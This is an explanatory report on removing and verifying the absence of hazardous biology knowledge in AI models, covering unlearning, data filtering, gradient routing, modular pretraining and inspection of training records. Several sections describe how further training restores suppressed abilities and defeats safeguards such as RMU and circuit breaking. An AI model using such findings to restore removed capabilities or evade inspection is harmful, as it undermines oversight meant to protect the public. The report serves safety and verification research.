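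Inspectors looking for hidden missiles or chips can compare the number they have counted with a factory's output. This does not work for model weights, because copying a file takes minutes, uses almost no materials and leaves the original unchanged. If an owner deletes 40 copies in front of an inspector, the inspector has no reliable total to compare that number with.

An alternative is to control the copies from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. If this began on the first day of training and the security held, erasing the data centre's storage would remove every copy. This would not work for a model whose weights had already left the data centre, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published for download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025)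 therefore describes an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before its release.

### Unlearning after training

During training, a computer repeatedly measures the model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next token of a text. For each weight w, the computer works out the gradient g, which is how quickly the loss rises as w increases. It then makes a small change in the opposite direction,

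w → w − ηg,

where η sets the size of the step. A page about viruses and a page about cookery adjust mostly the same weights, so nobody can later point to the ones that store what the model knows about viruses.

Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text, one on the unwanted subject and one on everything else. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign for the unwanted text,

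w → w + ηg,

so that the model gets worse at predicting it. A more careful method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which works on the numbers the model calculates internally as it reads. For unwanted text, it adjusts the weights until those internal numbers point in a fixed random direction. For other text, it penalises any departure from the numbers the original model produced.

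*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three open models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The paper measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2 per cent before unlearning.

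Gradient ascent lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 25.0 per cent, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 82.4 to 28.1 per cent, and it could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems. RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 44.1 per cent and left general knowledge unchanged. By these scores, RMU had removed much of the hazardous knowledge with almost no other damage.

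The researchers then further trained each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio rose to 78.3 per cent. This training had not retaught the subject, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights while RMU kept the model from using it. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could restore the ability without intending to or noticing.

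O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Its effect faded quickly when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. They quote an earlier paper's explanation that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability without removing it.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to stop a model from learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. In the strictest version, they removed every suspect document, about 8 per cent of the total in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the suspect documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones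 back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the filtered subject, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Further training on Wikipedia did not improve these scores. The filtered models also withstood further training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards could resist.

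The researchers note that this is little training in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training. They think good text on a truly dangerous subject may be harder to obtain than the computing time. Creating the test and its accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000.

Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text and can miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise ordinary article. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that an earlier model learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They instead filtered individual tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject.

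The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though the largest models in use are far bigger than these.

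A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when a passage containing the answer came before the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of their defences, alone or together, withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore restricts a model less when the model is connected to a search engine, although the user could also search without the model.

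### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Some researchers let the model learn the unwanted subject but control which weights store it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method of this kind that multiplies each gradient by a number m chosen according to the text,

w → w − ηmg.

If m is zero, the text does not change that weight, so the developer can reserve some weights for a subject and prevent texts on that subject from changing the others.

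In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do much of the remaining processing. They used different training rules for different texts.

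1. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were set to zero, so the model learned to manage without them.
3. The remaining articles could change any weight.
4. After training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero.

When the researchers compared versions that were equally good at other subjects, the final model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

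The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its ability in Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Once training on the labelled stories had made the reserved weights good at Spanish, training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed those weights too. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

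Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added separate modules to the model instead of reserving existing weights. A model with 800 million parameters had one module each for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the labels were missing, the model with a module switched off still predicted text in that field as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as one that had completed 85 per cent. Even 60 per cent sounds high for a removed ability, probably in part because general skill with language helps with any text.

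Both methods have to begin with the first stage of training. Jin and colleagues instead developed a way to move knowledge within a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The Qwen model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight per token, along with one that is always active.

In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. They trained only these copies on hazardous text, and trained the router to send such text to them. They trained the original experts on ordinary text, with the copies left out. Then they removed the copies and used RMU to weaken any hazardous knowledge that remained. The Qwen model's score on WMDP-Bio fell to 32.4 per cent, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent.

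After 250 million tokens of further training, that model scored 42.8 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 78.3 per cent for the model treated with RMU alone. However, the researchers trained the model with the extra experts attached and removed them only afterwards, so any relearned knowledge could collect in the parts they were about to remove. Someone who downloaded the public version would train it without those experts. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can keep improving its own model and still remove the ability before release, but it does not show how well the released model would resist retraining by others.

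### How much retraining restores the ability

Several experiments measured how much text on a removed subject a model needs to become as good at it as a model from which nothing was removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medicine for models of up to about one billion parameters. They also tested filtering combined with unlearning, training models on filtered text but taking one gradient-ascent step on the filtered-out medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

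| Experiment | Method | Text needed to restore the ability | Share of original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005 per cent |
| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007 per cent |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 0.001 per cent |
| | Filtering with repeated gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 0.01 per cent |
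| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 million | 0.4 per cent |
| | Strict filtering | 92 million | 2.5 per cent |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 2.5 per cent |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weapons-related biology, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering documents | Still resistant after 305 million | More than 0.05 per cent |

Experiments differ widely on how much data it takes to undo filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, were enough. Shilov and colleagues needed roughly 900 times as many for a model a quarter of the size.

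Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but tested them on medical research articles. Even their unfiltered model may have been trained on few such articles, so a filtered model could match it after a little retraining on them, partly by learning how they are written. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing, and their unfiltered model had been trained on well over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer particular questions, which requires knowing facts as well as being familiar with the style of the text. A rule that required an ability to be "hard to restore" would therefore have to specify the test, the retraining text and the level that counts as restored.

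Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. RMU was much easier to undo than filtering in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, and it added little to filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's. Repeated gradient ascent during training made restoration about 20 times harder than filtering alone in the largest model and three times harder in the smallest. It hardly affected general ability but somewhat reduced ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even so, the largest model needed only about two million tokens to recover, and a determined owner could easily collect that much text on an ordinary subject like medicine.

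### Whether weights can be a component

An ordinary model has no separate part for virology that a law could specify. Selective gradient masking and similar methods create one, because the developer decides before training which weights to reserve. Given the weights file and a list of the reserved positions, an inspector could check within minutes that the weights there are all zero. With Jin and colleagues' method, the inspector could count the experts in each layer and see that the extra eight are missing.

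A check can show that the named weights are absent, but the rest of the model may still have the ability. When Jin and colleagues removed the extra experts from Intern-S2, another of their models, the WMDP-Bio score fell only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. The remaining knowledge was in the original experts and in shared parts of the model that the method had not changed. RMU was needed to bring the score down to 29.6 per cent, and further training can undo that kind of treatment.

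The researchers did show that the extra experts mattered. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts, the Intern-S2 score hardly changed. An inspector could ask for the same comparison, just as one might ask whether a missile tube can still launch without its gas generator. A rule could then define the component as the weights that the developer reserved for a subject, and require evidence that removing them takes away most of the model's ability in that subject.

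Even if the weights had an exact boundary, somebody would have to decide which training text belongs to the subject being removed, such as whether an article about vaccines counts as virology or ordinary medicine. After Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from their models, the models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell. Ten biology and health subjects accounted for between 57 and 75 per cent of that fall, though they make up only 15 per cent of the test. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

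A removed part is also easy to put back. In Roland and colleagues' model, changing a module's setting from zero to one restored the ability in full. Reattaching the extra experts to the Qwen model raised its WMDP-Bio score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. The researchers intended this because they want developers to serve a full version to trusted customers and a reduced one to everyone else. If a treaty required the ability to be removed permanently, the owner would also have to delete the removed weights. Those weights are also a file, so nobody can prove that no copy remains.

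### What a failed question leaves open

A model that answers questions badly may lack the knowledge, or it may have knowledge that the test does not bring out. The RMU version of Qwen still had such knowledge when it scored 44.1 per cent. Scores can also change with the software around a model, and an owner under inspection may want the model to score badly.

Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers on a test with four choices and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is

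k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k.

A score of 32.4 per cent then means that the model knows about 10 per cent of the answers. Even a score of exactly 25 per cent does not prove that it knows none. On a test of 868 questions, like one that O'Brien and colleagues used, lucky or unlucky guesses can easily shift the score by three percentage points, so the model might still know about 4 per cent of the answers. How much this matters depends on which answers it knows.

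An inspector using the standard version of WMDP-Bio might also make the opposite error, concluding that a filtered model still had the ability when it was only good at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scored 46 per cent on that version. They therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

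Retraining a model is a stronger test of whether knowledge has been removed than asking it questions, because hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that retraining tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### What training records could add

Training records could also support a claim that a model lacks an ability, by showing that it was never trained on the relevant material. The developer could keep a list of every training document with its hash, the filter's settings, and the versions of the model saved during training. Inspectors could search the list for forbidden subjects and rerun the filter on a random sample of the documents.

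They would also have to check that the records describe the real training run. They could rerun parts of it, as they would with other declared work in a data centre, by training one saved version on the listed documents and checking whether the result matches the next saved version. Accounting for nearly all the chips' time would leave little for secret training on the missing subject. However, the experiments show that such training might need very little time. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the text that undid filtering was a two-hundred-thousandth of the original amount, far too little to detect from any record of chip hours.

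The inspectors would then need to know that the trained model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart propose running tests in a secure area of the chip, which can confirm that the code and weights being tested match those used in training or deployment. Developers already have some of this technology, though current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

Even accurate records do not show that a filter caught everything. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, although fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a collection contained a million hazardous documents, a filter with that catch rate would miss 20,000, almost as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to build their list of terms. Records would at least let inspectors estimate this number and examine the kinds of documents the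 filter missed.

Developers have so far disclosed little of this information. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Safety, as well as commercial secrecy, is a reason to withhold such details. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they had filtered out, because a collection of material too dangerous for a model to read would help people who want to cause harm. Inspectors would probably have to examine such records at the developer's site, with the same protections as for the weights.

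Records would be most useful for a model trained on filtered data from the beginning. If a model lost an ability later, the records would show that a more capable version once existed, and inspectors would have to ask what happened to it. The developer might well have kept it for trusted customers, as Shilov and colleagues suggest doing for medical research and defence against biological attacks.
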